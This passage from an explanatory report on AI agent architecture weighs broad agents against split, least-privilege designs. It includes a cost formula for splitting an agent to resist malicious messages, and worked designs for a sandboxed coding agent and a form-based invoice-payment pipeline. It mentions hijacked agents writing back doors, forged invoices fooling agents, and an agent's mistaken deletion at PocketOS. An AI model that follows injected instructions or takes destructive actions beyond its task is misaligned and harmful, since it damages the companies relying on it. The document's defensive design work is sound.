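A broad agent also has more opportunities to choose the wrong tool. Li gave models libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that they chose well until the library reached a certain size, after which their accuracy dropped sharply. Similar skills caused much of the confusion. Having the model choose a group of skills first, then a skill within it, reduced the problem without splitting the agent into several.

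### Tools, agents and services

Some researchers proposed that AI would be safer as a tool that gives advice and leaves people to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that such tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. Waiting for a person to approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that let their systems act would have an advantage. Agents would also become more capable, because they could choose what data to collect, what to try next and how much computing power to use on a problem.

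Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could. In Drexler's view, someone who wants a bridge designed gains little by getting the design from a system that pursues broad goals of its own.

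Gwern's and Drexler's positions overlap more than they seem to. Gwern mainly argues for letting AI act without waiting for a person, which doesn't require giving it access to everything. A service that pays invoices of up to $500 without asking anyone is both an agent in Gwern's sense and a bounded service in Drexler's. Products have since moved towards agents that act on their own, as Gwern predicted, but these agents do much of their work by calling ordinary software with narrow functions.

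An agent that decides for itself what information to gather will do better if it can look in more places, but least privilege limits where it can look. For example, a bug may come from a settings file that nobody thought to give the agent access to.

Drexler's approach also depends on combining services with little overhead. The results from financial research support him, while those from Minecraft and customer service don't. But the teams in these experiments coordinated through language models, which adds a lot of overhead. A fixed form or an ordinary program adds much less, and developers can test it properly.

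Competition may push companies to grant agents more access than is good for everyone. A company that gets all the extra productivity from a broad agent but bears only part of the loss from a breach has a reason to allow too much, and voluntary guidance does little to change that. When thieves used Drift's tokens, for example, much of the stolen data belonged to customers of the companies that had connected Drift.

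### When a split pays for itself

A company can compare the cost of a split with the losses it prevents. Let s be the amount by which a split reduces the expected loss from each malicious message, and f the share of tasks that contain one. If the split adds a cost of c to each task, including the value of tasks that now fail, it is worthwhile when:

f × s > c

In the earlier example based on Cheng and Tsao's results, with $100,000 at stake, s is about $2,800. If each task is worth $5 and the split causes 28 more failures per hundred tasks, as in the customer service tests, those failures cost $1.40 per task. Ten cents of extra model use brings c to $1.50. The split then pays for itself if at least one task in about 1,900 contains an attack.

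If the possible losses are a hundred times smaller, s is only about $28, and the split would break even only if one task in 19 contained an attack.

These figures are only an illustration, because they combine results from unrelated systems and few companies know how often attackers target them. The calculation also leaves out accidents and the cost of building the split. But it shows why the size of the possible loss usually matters more than the price of a few extra model calls. A company that can reduce the possible loss more cheaply, by removing a permission or keeping a good backup, may not need to split the agent.

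### A coding agent and a payments agent

A broader agent is better for fixing bugs in code. It can't know in advance which files matter, and what it finds in one file determines where it looks next. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams of agents did no better than single agents at this work, and Jacob and colleagues' strict split fixed about a third fewer bugs. Most mistakes are also easy to reverse if the agent works on a copy of the code.

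One general agent is therefore the better choice, as long as it works in a sandbox. There it can read the whole project, edit its own copy and run any command. Its test database contains invented data, and the agent has no credentials for live systems, so a mistaken deletion like the one at PocketOS would destroy nothing of value. The sandbox's network rules allow access only to the services the agent needs for building and testing. A separate system with its own identity deploys changes after tests and a human review, because a hijacked agent could still write a back door.

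Splitting this agent makes more sense if strangers can file bug reports and the project contains private code or secrets. The company could then hide the reports from the acting agent and give it short hints instead. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this design fixed as many bugs as an undefended agent. If only employees file reports, splitting the agent may not be worthwhile.

Narrow components suit invoice payment. Invoices come from outside the company, and anyone can send a forged one. Payments are hard to reverse, and the decision to pay usually depends on a few facts that fit on a form. Companies may also have to separate preparing a payment from approving it. Microsoft notes that financial firms often require one agent to prepare a transaction and another to validate it. However, two agents built on the same model may accept the same forgery.

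This work suits the split described earlier, in which a reading agent fills in a form and the bank account comes from the company's own records. Fixed code would also compare the form with the purchase and delivery records and block duplicate payments. Payments above a set limit would need a person's approval. No model in the system could change a supplier's bank details or raise the limit.

This design will reject some legitimate invoices, such as one for a partial delivery at a renegotiated price. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and 5% don't fit the form, someone has to deal with 50 of them. A general agent could help by reading the contract, correspondence and delivery notes, then explaining the discrepancy to the person who decides. It would need broad access to records, but no ability to pay anyone or send messages outside the company.
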